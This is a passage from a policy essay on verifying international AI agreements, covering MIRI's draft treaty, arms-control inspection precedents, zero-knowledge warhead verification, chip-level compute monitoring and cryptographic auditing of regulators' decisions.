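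Companies own most of the assets that AI inspectors would want to see. A treaty binds governments, so each government would need a domestic law that makes its companies admit inspectors, like the one the United States passed for chemical inspections. Most of the harm from a leak would also fall on the companies. If a Chinese inspector memorised an American company's training method, the US government might still consider the agreement a success, even though the company had lost its lead. Companies should therefore be able to invoke managed access and complain about inspectors themselves, instead of depending on their government to do so.

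Many data centres are also outside the home country of the company that uses them. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the superpowers had stationed missiles on their allies' territory, so inspections there needed the allies' consent. Inspecting an American company's cluster in the Gulf or in Europe would similarly need the host country's consent.

Giving each side the same number of inspections would be less even-handed for AI than it was for missiles. The American and Russian arsenals were similar in size and kind, so each side learned roughly comparable things from its 18 visits. If one side has better algorithms, the other would learn more from the same kind of visit. Negotiators may have to match what each side risks revealing, which is much harder to measure than the number of visits.

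### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn these precedents into an AI treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. It proposes a halt led by the United States and China. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal everywhere, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

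Each state would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing, but they could not take away data or storage devices. This part of the draft follows arms control closely. It would treat the United States and China more equally than the NPT treats its members, because both would accept the same limits as everyone else.

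The plan for suspicious undeclared sites is much weaker. A challenge inspection would need consensus on an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues say they modelled this mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reverses the convention's most important feature, which is that inspections go ahead unless uninvolved states stop them. The convention's voting rule would not work for a two-member council either, because it excludes the accuser and the accused, which would leave nobody to vote.

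An accused state could also block a finding against it, because the council would need consensus to find a violation. The state would only have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The draft also lets any member take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort on credible evidence of a forbidden project. The council would not have to approve these actions in advance and would only review them, again by consensus. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese data centre, China could lawfully prevent both an inspection and a finding of a violation. The United States would be left with sanctions, an appeal to the UN Security Council (where China also has a veto) and force.

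A better rule would give the United States and China each a fixed number of challenge inspections that they could use without a vote, like the quotas in New START. The draft already caps these inspections at 20 a year in any member's territory, so each country could have, say, ten a year in the other. This would go beyond the precedents, because New START's quotas covered only declared sites and no state has used the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to request an inspection anywhere. To accept this rule, the host would need strong managed access, perhaps with information barriers, which show inspectors only an agreed result such as pass or fail.

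The draft makes the two governments mainly responsible for overseeing the inspectors. A technical body would coordinate most of the inspection work, and the council would appoint its head, set its budget and oversee it. The draft does include some useful checks. The technical body's staff would view training data under supervision, and their access would be logged. Both the accuser and the host would approve the team for a challenge inspection, and a state could watch while foreign inspectors interviewed its researchers.

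But nobody outside the council would audit the technical body, and the rules conflict on what inspectors may share. During a challenge inspection, inspectors may tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement. Yet another clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to support verification efforts that build on their intelligence agencies. This is close to the opposite of Blix's rule. It may be tolerable between the two superpowers, since each would know that the other's inspectors worked for a rival, as both did at Votkinsk and Magna. It is much worse for every other member. India, for example, would open its data centres to the technical body knowing that American and Chinese intelligence would get the full results, and would get no comparable view of American or Chinese data centres.

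An independent audit office could fix some of this. It would answer to members outside the council, check the access logs and the inspectors' equipment, and investigate complaints from states and companies. The United States and China might object that this would expose their secrets to smaller states, but the auditors could work on site and report only whether inspectors had followed the rules. The two superpowers would be asking every other state to accept roughly the same terms.

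### Open to each other, mostly closed to the public

Arms control treaties have opened governments to one another far more than to their own citizens. Russian inspectors, for example, could count the warheads on American missiles that American journalists could not get near. The notifications that the United States and the Soviet successor states exchanged under the INF Treaty were "not releasable", according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a research project on Russia's arsenal. The 1991 START treaty came with a classified agreement on exchanging site coordinates and diagrams. States' declarations to the IAEA are confidential, and Open Skies members shared their aerial images with one another but did not have to publish them.

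New START was a partial exception, because the public could see totals for each side. In March 2012, the United States declared 1,737 deployed warheads and Russia declared 1,492. The State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* also shows that by October of that year the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia had used 12. Citizens could see from these figures whether the system was running, but they could not check what the inspectors found.

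Under MIRI's draft agreement, the head of the technical body may release detailed information to the public if this seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but has no duty to publish routine figures. A state that used force would have to publish a statement explaining its purpose and targets, but the public might not learn of the dispute until after the strike. The parties could publish the number of declared clusters, inspections, refusals and unresolved complaints every six months with little downside. None of those figures would help anyone build a model, and the public could tell from a sudden rise in refusals that the agreement was in trouble while governments still had time to save it.

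## Checking AI work without exposing secrets

MIRI's draft would let inspectors monitor a data centre but not take any data away, so they would need another way to find out what the chips were computing. Nuclear weapons scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning how to build one.

### Information barriers

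One solution is an information barrier, which shows the inspector only an agreed result. Britain and Norway began designing one together in 2007, in the first joint attempt at this kind of research by a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes built from a shared design. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a container, and an electronic unit compares them with those of the declared material. The unit then shows a green or red light and deletes everything it has recorded.

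The partners first tried the device on a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt, so that Norway would not learn anything about real weapons. A later version checks only whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold, because a country may keep the exact mixture secret. The partners tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012.

The host needs to know that the device leaks nothing, for instance through a hidden transmitter. The inspector needs to know that the result is genuine, since a host could wire the green light to come on whatever the container holds. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Either check is fairly easy on its own. Doing both is harder because whoever has the device last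 could tamper with it, so each side wants to be the last to examine it in private.

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, combine joint design with random selection. The two sides design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand. The host then checks several identical copies. The inspector randomly picks one to use in the inspection and takes one or more of the others home to dismantle. The host can trust the copy in use because it has checked and guarded it. The inspector can't dismantle the copy in use, but a host that rigged some copies couldn't know which ones the inspector would take apart.

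Suppose the host prepares ten copies and the inspector takes one home to dismantle and uses another. The host does best by rigging five, which gives it about a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles a clean one. If the inspector takes three home, the host's best chance falls to about 13%. These figures assume that dismantling a rigged copy always exposes it. MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding all the copies could become cumbersome and expensive.

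Random selection also works with the roles reversed. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020), the inspector makes the detectors and the host can test a random subset, even if the tests destroy them.

MacArthur and colleagues also expect reciprocity to help, because a host has less reason to exploit its position if it will be the inspector on the next visit. That incentive would be missing if a government inspected AI companies but never had to accept an inspection itself.

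Confidence is hard to establish even when both sides design the equipment together. The British and Norwegian team wrote two versions of the software, one in a high-level language and one in low-level code, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the partners still described the device as a research tool and expected problems if it were used in a real inspection.

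### The warhead protocol in numbers

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it, so a flaw in the electronics could expose the measurement. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a method that avoids this risk by never measuring the secret. The method applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to a physical object.

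The inspector first chooses a reference warhead, or template, at random from a deployment site, where a fake is unlikely. The inspector then tests whether other items match it. A beam of neutrons passes through each sealed container, and detectors on the far side count how many get through. The detectors hold tiny drops of superheated liquid that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Because the detectors contain no electronics, neither side can hack them.

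Before the test, the two sides agree on a target count, such as 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would record with nothing in the way. The host knows the warhead's design, so it can predict the count at every position. Suppose the template lets through enough neutrons at one position to make 620 bubbles. The host secretly preloads that detector with 380 bubbles, under an opaque cover, so the measurement brings it to 1,000. A second warhead of the same design also gives 1,000. The inspector knew that number in advance, so she learns nothing about the 620. But a fake that lets through only enough neutrons to make 550 bubbles gives 930.

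A single reading of 930 does not prove cheating, because counts vary at random. The typical variation is the square root of the count, or about 32, and 930 is a little more than twice that far below the target. A real warhead would give a reading that low about 1.4% of the time. Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated an array of 367 detectors in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. With that many detectors, about five would read that low by chance.

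The inspector therefore needs many measurements. If ten readings each fall short by 70 on average, they add up to 9,300 instead of 10,000. The random variation in the total is only about 100, so the shortfall is seven times the noise. In the simulation, the fake had lead rings instead of tungsten ones. With 60 to 150 detectors, depending on the statistical test, the inspector would miss it less than 1% of the time. Catching the fake this reliably meant that 5% of genuine items also failed and needed a second test.

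The noise could leak the secret if the host used the same preload every time. With a preload of exactly 380, the totals would vary by only about 25, the square root of 620, and an inspector with enough readings could calculate the hidden number from that spread. The host therefore has to let the preload vary at random too, so that the spread of the totals depends only on the agreed 1,000.

A dishonest host could try to hide a fake by giving its detector a preload of 450, which would bring the fake's 550 up to 1,000. To prevent this, the host has to offer detectors in pairs, and the inspector decides which one goes on the template and which on the test item. If the host offers one detector preloaded with 380 and another with 450, half the time the inspector will swap them, and the template will read 1,070 and the fake 930. A host that cheats this way has about a 3% chance of going undetected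 for five rounds. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

The host could instead load both detectors with 415, making the template read 1,035 and the fake 965. Each reading would differ from the target of 1,000 by only about as much as the typical noise, but repeated measurements would still expose the difference. A host that cheats also loses its protection, because the gaps between the readings and 1,000 reveal how the fake differs from the real warhead.

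The protocol proves only that two items match. If the template is a fake, every matching fake will pass, so the inspection depends on how the inspector chose the template and whether anyone could have swapped it afterwards.

### A test with metal cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a small version of the system. In place of a warhead, they used two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood. They placed seven preloaded detectors behind the cubes, exposed the cubes to neutrons ten times for about four minutes each, and added up the counts. The target was 1,191.

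An identical arrangement gave readings scattered around the target, as the theory predicted. The system clearly detected three fakes: one with the pattern reversed left to right, one with an extra steel cube, and one with a steel cube missing. The result was marginal for a fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine match would give a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so an inspector would probably want to repeat the test.

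Philippe and colleagues also calculated a cheating host's chance of escaping detection in a larger inspection. Suppose the ten items are a template and nine fakes. The host prepares nine preloads to suit the fakes and one to suit the template, and the inspector assigns them at random. The template has a 10% chance of getting its own preload, in which case everything matches. If the test misses 10% of mismatches, the host also escapes in 10% of the remaining cases, which adds 9 percentage points. The host's total chance of escaping is 19%, which further rounds would reduce.

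The experiment supports the basic method, but it used only one beam energy and one viewing angle, and no nuclear material. Later work has tried other physical methods. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the host places a filter of unknown thickness in the beam, so inspectors can learn at most the combined mass and composition of the object and the filter. This reveals a little about the object, but the host can make the filter thick enough that the result is useless to a weapons designer.

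### What inspectors need to know about AI

AI is easier to check than a warhead in one respect. Two identical files produce the same hash, the short string used in a cryptographic commitment, so a Verifier can confirm that two models match without seeing either. It is much harder to prove which model the chips are running and whether they are doing anything else. The Verifier has four checks to make. The first two are whether a declaration is accurate and whether the declared work complies with the rules. The other two come from Baker and colleagues, who split the search for undeclared work into ruling out extra work on the declared chips and ruling out other large collections of chips that the Prover has hidden.

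A Prover that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If a regime would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, its chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%. Better tests of declared models would not change that figure.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. The first uses security features inside AI chips. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which can keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential Computing lets two parties submit encrypted material to a program that both have read. The chip runs the program without showing either party the other's material, and signs the result. A government could then test a company's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the company.

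This is probably the closest AI equivalent of an information barrier. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have all introduced or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. The supplier is another weak point, because China and the United States each have little reason to trust chips designed in the other country.

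The second layer uses network taps, devices that intercept data passing between chips. The Verifier compares this traffic with what the Prover declared. Both sides can examine the taps. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip. The taps would carry extremely sensitive data, so the host would have to be sure they could not send it anywhere else. Joint design and random selection would suit the taps well.

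The third layer combines sensors, such as power meters, with repeat runs. The Prover declares its work and keeps records of it. A small, physically secured cluster reruns parts of the declared work to check whether the results match, and the sensors measure how heavily the original chips were used. The Verifier then checks whether the declared work accounts for all that activity.

For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the Verifier can account for 95% of them, 360,000 are unaccounted for. That is enough to run the whole cluster for 36 hours, or 500 chips all month. Whether this matters depends on what the agreement forbids, and it will matter more as better algorithms accomplish more with each chip-hour.

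The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which all rely on people. States could start using them quickly, since all have precedents and need little new technology, but their reliability is harder to estimate. A whistleblower programme will probably work better against a project with 2,000 employees than against one with 20 loyal employees, and the reliability of an interview depends on how well people can lie.

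Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, so that one could catch what another missed. This seems right for chips and whistleblowers, which would fail for different reasons. But network taps and power sensors would probably both need secure clusters to analyse their data, and a state that secretly controlled those clusters could defeat both layers.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

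*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres. They would also build a mutually verified data centre that could run computations without revealing private data. This shared centre could analyse evidence from ordinary data centres and release only a verdict.

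The shared centre would make certification and authentication more manageable. Two rival states would struggle to examine every chip in every data centre, but they could watch the construction of one small site, inspect its hardware and read its code. They would still have to trust the hardware in ordinary data centres to send accurate evidence. Harack and colleagues discuss putting the centre in a neutral location, which might help if neither side wanted the other to guard it.

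Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. They still conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on data centre computation within a few years if those states made a serious effort. They rate three kinds of agreement as follows.

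| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on data centre computation | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term. They agree that most technical methods need years of work, but argue that states could often make up for this with physical access. For instance, inspectors could count chips and install cameras now instead of waiting for chips that can prove their own location. The two reports differ mainly in their assumptions about how much access states would accept. Physical access would help a great deal in a crisis that frightened both governments, but it exposes more secrets, so it would be hard to agree on in calmer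 times.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simple limit on how chips communicate. Engineers would connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables and monitor the site, but would not need to see any code. Because the limit would not show them what a finished model is doing, it would suit a cap on training better than a ban on particular uses.

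### Checking the evaluators' tests

A government that tests a company's model in a sealed environment also has to show that the test is sound. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. The company needs to know that the test program won't copy its model's weights or fail the model regardless of its answers, but the government can't let the company read all the questions.

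Harack and colleagues recommend letting both sides read the program that runs the test, but letting only the evaluator know the questions. Baker and colleagues add that the program could let the evaluator query the model without seeing its weights, and could release only a pass or fail. A single pass or fail contains too little information for an evaluator to use it to steal a model.

These measures protect the company's secrets, but they do not show that the questions are fair. Random selection could help with that too. Suppose the evaluator prepares twenty sets of questions and publishes a cryptographic commitment to each. The company chooses five at random, and the evaluator opens them for the company's experts to examine. The evaluator then discards those five and tests the model with some of the rest. If four of the twenty sets were rigged, the company would have about a 72% chance of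 choosing at least one of them. The evaluator would lose a quarter of its questions, which is a serious drawback if biologists spent months writing them. Checking whether the regulator acted on the results consistently would still require a record of its decisions.

An independent auditor with clearance could instead read all twenty sets without using up any questions. The company would then have to trust the auditor, and its rivals would have to trust that the company had not chosen a friendly one. This is probably still the better option for the most dangerous subjects, because questions about biological weapons could themselves be hazardous.

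### What works now and what needs development

States could immediately use the least technical methods: visits, cameras, interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence. Confidential Computing is commercially available, and an evaluator and a company used it together in the British pilot. But both were willing partners, so the pilot does not show that the technology would stop a government with years to attack it.

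Most of the other hardware was still at the research stage when these reports appeared in 2024 and 2025. Baker and colleagues list open problems that include checking that a finished chip matches its published design, building tamper-proof enclosures, and detecting data that a Prover has designed to fool a repeat run. AI systems also don't always produce exactly the same output twice, which complicates repeat runs. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A working device would still have to survive attempts by both sides to break it.

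All three reports treat governments, as well as companies, as possible Provers. The table shows how well each method would work on a government's own data centres.

| Method | Readiness | Use on a government's data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Available now | Possible, but inspectors see the site |
| Security features in chips | On sale, but probably hackable | Possible if the other side trusts the supplier |
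| Network taps | Needs development | Difficult, because the taps handle secret data |
| Power sensors and repeat runs | Needs development | Possible, but power use may reveal when an agency is busy |
| Limits on links between chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Promising, because inspectors need not see any code |
| Mutually verified data centre | Needs a few years of serious effort | Promising if the government will submit its records |
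| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Weak if the government can punish those who talk |
| National intelligence | Available now | Already in use between states, but outsiders can't check the findings |

Governments often buy the same kinds of chips as companies, so there is no technical reason to exempt them from inspection. But they are harder to inspect because they can control more of the conditions. A company's employee can report it to a regulator, but an intelligence officer who describes a secret cluster may go to prison. A government may also be able to order a domestic chip supplier to change the software that inspectors rely on. Domestic auditors would therefore need legal protection for their sources and some evidence from equipment that the government doesn't control.

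The public could also see more of the results than it usually does in arms control. An information barrier is designed to give a pass or fail result that reveals no secrets, so publishing that result should be safe. People would still have to trust that the two governments were not hiding each other's violations. The British and Norwegian partners argue that other countries are likely to have more confidence in a process developed by many states than in one developed by only two. An AI agreement could similarly have a country with no frontier laboratory help design and select the devices.

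### Why military sites are hardest

A UK-Norway Initiative exercise in December 2010 showed how ordinary security can defeat an inspection. Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment that stood in for a warhead store. The British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests instead of offering help. The two countries were allies, and both wanted to learn from the exercise.

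The hosts would not share building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made, and they described the building in ambiguous terms. The inspectors could not identify routes for removing material, judge whether their seals would work on the containers, or rule out that the host might fool the radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules cut their time further. The inspectors left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantlement process. A perfect information barrier would not have fixed this, because a green light means little if the inspector doesn't know what the host might have done to the container beforehand.

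A military data centre would pose a similar problem. Inspectors would need to know how the buildings connect, where the power goes and which cables leave the site, and an attacker would want the same information. The size of the cluster, or even its existence, may be secret. Managed access can protect unrelated equipment, but only if both sides have agreed in detail on what inspectors may see. The British and Norwegian partners concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be useful, because a cautious host will restrict them too heavily. They also suggested that states ask why each piece of information is classified, since they could share some of it with inspectors and change their security arrangements to compensate.

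Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If an army trained its models in a separate building with its own power supply, inspectors could check that building without entering a base. Existing clusters would be expensive to move, and a government might prefer the protection of a base. But the recommendation could apply to new construction, so it matters more while countries are still building large data centres.

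Weapons that carry their own AI are even harder to verify. Inspectors can fit monitoring equipment in a data centre, which stays in one place, but a drone's owner would be unlikely to accept a foreign device that might reveal the drone's position or fail in combat. Even if inspectors approved the drone's software, the owner could load a different version after they left. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of such weapons after five years of work, so an agreement could more realistically cover the data centres where armies train the models than how each weapon behaves in the field.

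## Recording regulators' decisions so that outsiders can audit them

A sealed test environment can show whether a regulator ran the test it promised, but not whether the regulator then treated laboratories with the same score alike. If the regulator's files are secret, it needs a way to prove that it followed its rules without revealing those files. Cryptographers have worked on the same problem for government surveillance, where courts and police often have good reasons to keep individual cases secret.

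### Proving compliance with a secret rule

Governments sometimes keep even the rules secret. In June 2004 the Washington Post revealed a Justice Department memo which concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of Al Qaeda or the Taliban. Until then, outsiders could not check whether interrogators were following the government's interpretation of the law, because they did not know what that interpretation was. The Brennan Center's *The New Era of Secret Law* uses the memo to introduce its study of such documents.

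*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposed a way to audit an agency that keeps both its records and its rule secret. The agency publishes cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that the records comply with the rule. The commitments go on a public ledger that nobody can edit, so officials can't back-date a record or delete one unnoticed. In one variant, an agency pays a fee for breaking a regulation without revealing the record.

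The public would learn that officials had followed some rule, but not whether the rule was lawful. For example, an agency that used the torture memo as its rule could have proved that it complied fully. The scheme is therefore most useful when a court or legislature has read and approved the rule.

An AI regulator should rarely need to keep its rules secret, because it can publish its procedure and keep only its tests secret. But if a rule is secret, publishing a commitment to it is better than publishing nothing. If the White House had published a commitment to its seven-page review framework on July 31, a judge who later read the document could have confirmed that nobody had rewritten it since then.

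When a commitment is published, people also learn that there is something to ask for. This makes a deep secret shallower, in the terms of Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010). A secret is "shallow" if the public knows that officials are withholding a particular item, and "deep" if a small group of officials hides even the secret's existence.

### How AUDIT works

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents AUDIT, a system that applies these tools to court orders requiring technology companies to give police their users' data. American judges often seal such orders and forbid the company to tell the user. The seals are meant to be temporary, but courts frequently forget to lift them. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, a figure the public knows only because Google chose to report it.

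Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had suggested attaching a public cover sheet to each sealed order. AUDIT adds cryptography to that idea:

1. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires.
2. The police agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request fits a judge's order.
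3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the data fit the order and the request.
4. At regular intervals, the courts jointly calculate totals, such as the number of orders for data from each company.
5. When a seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment, and can check that the document is the original.

Suppose an order covers one email address. The judge and the agency each publish a commitment to the address. The commitments look unrelated because each includes its own random number, but the agency can prove they hide the same address. As with the warhead protocol, outsiders learn only that two hidden things match. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under AUDIT, no judge would have published a commitment matching a forged order.

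A proof that identifies a particular order could reveal which judge approved the surveillance and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of, say, the last 1,000 orders, without revealing which one.

AUDIT calculates the totals with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their figures. In a simplified version with three appeals courts, a judge who issued 7 orders splits that number into random-looking shares of 58, −91 and 40, and sends one to each court. Another judge, who issued 4 orders, sends −20, 63 and −39. Each court adds the two shares it received, which gives 38, −28 and 1, and the courts combine these sums to publish the total of 11. No court sees either judge's number. AUDIT uses the 12 regional federal appeals courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one court keeps its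 shares safe.

### Speed and adoption

Frankle and colleagues tested AUDIT on a single 16-core computer with invented data. Once the shares had arrived, totalling figures from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the roughly 900 federal judges, took less than 20 seconds. When the judges did the calculation themselves instead of relying on the appeals courts, a total for 300 of them took nearly eight minutes. Questions about thresholds, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google data, were much slower and took tens of minutes in the largest tests.

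Each zero-knowledge proof was 287 bytes long. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking it took under 0.4 seconds even when it covered 1,000 orders. Speed is not a serious obstacle, since courts and companies publish surveillance statistics only once or twice a year. The setup is more of a concern because it requires secret random values, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court and other institutions generate the values jointly, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent this.

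MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where AUDIT was developed, announced in August 2018 that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges. No court appears to have adopted it since, but courts have tried simpler reforms. In Washington, DC, prosecutors and the court clerk agreed in 2017 on standard case titles that give the company, the number of accounts and the suspected offence, but not the target's name. In *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold* (2020), the chief judge of the federal trial court there made prosecutors responsible for tracking 180-day deadlines on seals and preparing redacted versions for release.

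Senator Ron Wyden's office reports in *Wyden, Daines, Booker and Lee Reintroduce Bill to Create Transparency* (2026) that courts issue hundreds of thousands of criminal surveillance orders a year and typically seal them indefinitely. *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* (Rosen and Sujeeth, 2026) describes a February appeals ruling under which the public may never see courts' reasons for particular gag orders.

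The bill, the *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026*, would provide some of the same accountability as AUDIT without cryptography. Courts would have to keep a public list of all orders, sealed or not, with the date, type of order, agency and type of crime, according to a summary from Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026). People would know that each order existed, but they would have to trust that a document the court unsealed later was the original, and they would have no proof that the police request had matched the order. An AI regulator could start with a list like this and add cryptographic commitments later.

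### SAMPL's independent checker

AUDIT relies on police and companies to record their own actions and report each other's omissions. In *SAMPL*, a design published in 2019, Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues object that either might forget, and that a company might fear retribution for reporting an agency. They cite an inspector general's finding that phone company employees had given the FBI customers' records after only a verbal or email request.

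SAMPL adds an independent body called the Enforcer. Its designers suggest giving this role to a government watchdog such as the Justice Department's inspector general. Every request and reply passes through the Enforcer, which checks that the police have asked only for the account and dates in the judge's order, and that the company has sent only messages from that period. It sees pseudonyms and encrypted emails, so it doesn't learn who the target is or what the messages contain.

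AUDIT can prove that the account in a request is the one the judge approved, so Panwar and colleagues are partly unfair when they also argue that its proofs show only that an agency knows what the order contains, not that it complied. Unlike the Enforcer, though, the proofs that Frankle and colleagues built and timed did not check whether a company had handed over too many messages.

In tests with invented emails on desktop computers, the main cryptographic checks on a reply covering 30 people and 50 days took just under ten seconds. SAMPL's weakness is that it relies heavily on the Enforcer. The design assumes that the Enforcer is honest and that police and companies never exchange data without its knowledge.

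### An AI regulator with twelve reviews

Imagine a regulator that reviews 12 frontier models in a year. A published rule requires it to finish each review within 30 days. It keeps its files closed for three years because they contain test questions, details of dangerous capabilities and companies' release plans.

When a company submits a model, the regulator writes an opening record with the company's name, the date, a hash of the model and the version of the test. Both sides sign it. The regulator prepares a commitment to the record for the public ledger and gives the company a signed receipt containing that commitment. When the regulator decides, it does the same with a closing record of the date, the score, the decision, the reasons and the name of the responsible official.

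Each commitment needs its own random number because the contents would otherwise be easy to guess. A closing record that held only one of 30 possible dates and a pass or fail would have 60 possible versions. A rival could hash all 60 in an instant and see which one matched the commitment. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) similarly uses random values to stop people from working out households' account balances.

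If the regulator posts each commitment on the day it signs the record, anyone can check the 30-day rule by counting the days, without further proof. But a company that sees a new entry might guess that a competitor is about to release a model. To avoid this, the regulator could post all its commitments at the end of each quarter and prove the length of each review in zero knowledge.

Pedersen commitments make it fairly simple for a regulator to prove that a review took no more than 30 days without revealing how long it took. A Pedersen commitment hides a number m as g^m × h^r, where g and h are public values and r is random. Dividing the commitment to the closing date by the commitment to the opening date gives a commitment to the difference. If a model arrived on day 103 of the year and the review ended on day 127, the hidden difference is 24. The regulator adds a range proof, which shows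 that the difference is between 0 and 30 without revealing it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) combines the same two tools to check whether a supplier claims to have shipped more than it received.

If the regulator posts records in batches, it can invent dates more easily, since the ledger no longer shows when the regulator wrote each record. The proof should therefore also show that the company signed the same dates.

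The regulator can publish totals in a similar way. It multiplies the 12 commitments to the reviews' lengths, which gives a commitment to the total length, and opens only that commitment. A total of 252 days would mean an average of 21 days per review. To count refusals, the regulator includes in each record a hidden 1 for a refusal and a hidden 0 otherwise. It must also prove that every hidden value is 0 or 1, because a hidden −1 could cancel out a real refusal. One regulator can calculate all this alone, but AUDIT's joint computation would be useful if, for example, California, New York and Illinois wanted a combined count of AI incidents without showing one another their own figures.

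Small totals can reveal individual results, as with the states' yearly incident counts. If the regulator reports one refusal in a year and 11 of the 12 models are on sale, anyone can work out which one it refused. Monthly totals would reveal more.

After three years, the regulator publishes the records and their random numbers, and anyone can check them against the ledger. If it doesn't, the unopened commitments remain visible. The regulator could claim to have lost a random number, so a second institution should hold a sealed copy. To keep a record closed for longer, the regulator should have to meet the usual legal tests for withholding.

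### Missing entries and collusion

Suppose the regulator spends 75 days on one review and posts nothing about it. The public sees only the other 11 reviews, each with a valid proof. But the company has a signed receipt containing a commitment that is not on the ledger, and it can prove the omission by publishing the receipt. A receipt with only a serial number would be weaker, because the regulator could give two companies the same number and let each believe the single ledger entry was its own.

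Records can also disagree. If a company logs a model's arrival as March 3 and the regulator records it as March 20, someone has to investigate which date is right. That is easier if both sides had to sign the opening record on the day the model arrived.

The company might prefer to stay silent, since it will need the same regulator's approval for its next model. In principle, it could complain anonymously. *ECO/CPO-DAG* describes a way to prove that two signed claims contradict each other without revealing them, and a similar proof might show that somebody holds a valid receipt with no matching entry. With only 12 reviews a year, though, the regulator could probably guess which company had complained. Requiring every company to routinely send its receipts to an independent auditor would be more practical, because no company would have to decide whether to complain.

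None of this works if the company and the regulator collude. They can agree to keep a review off the ledger or sign a false date, and every published proof will still be valid. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that AUDIT has this weakness. They rely on judges, who can ask for the ledger entries when prosecutors use the data as evidence.

The release of a model is a similar public moment in an AI regulator's work. If the law required a ledger entry before a covered model could be released, and the entry had to name the model once it was on sale, anyone could compare the ledger with the market. This would expose a missing review of a released model even if the developer and the regulator both wanted to hide it. Finding a false date, a rigged score or a missing review of a model that the company uses only internally would still take access logs, emails or a whistleblower.

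### AI-assisted grant evaluation

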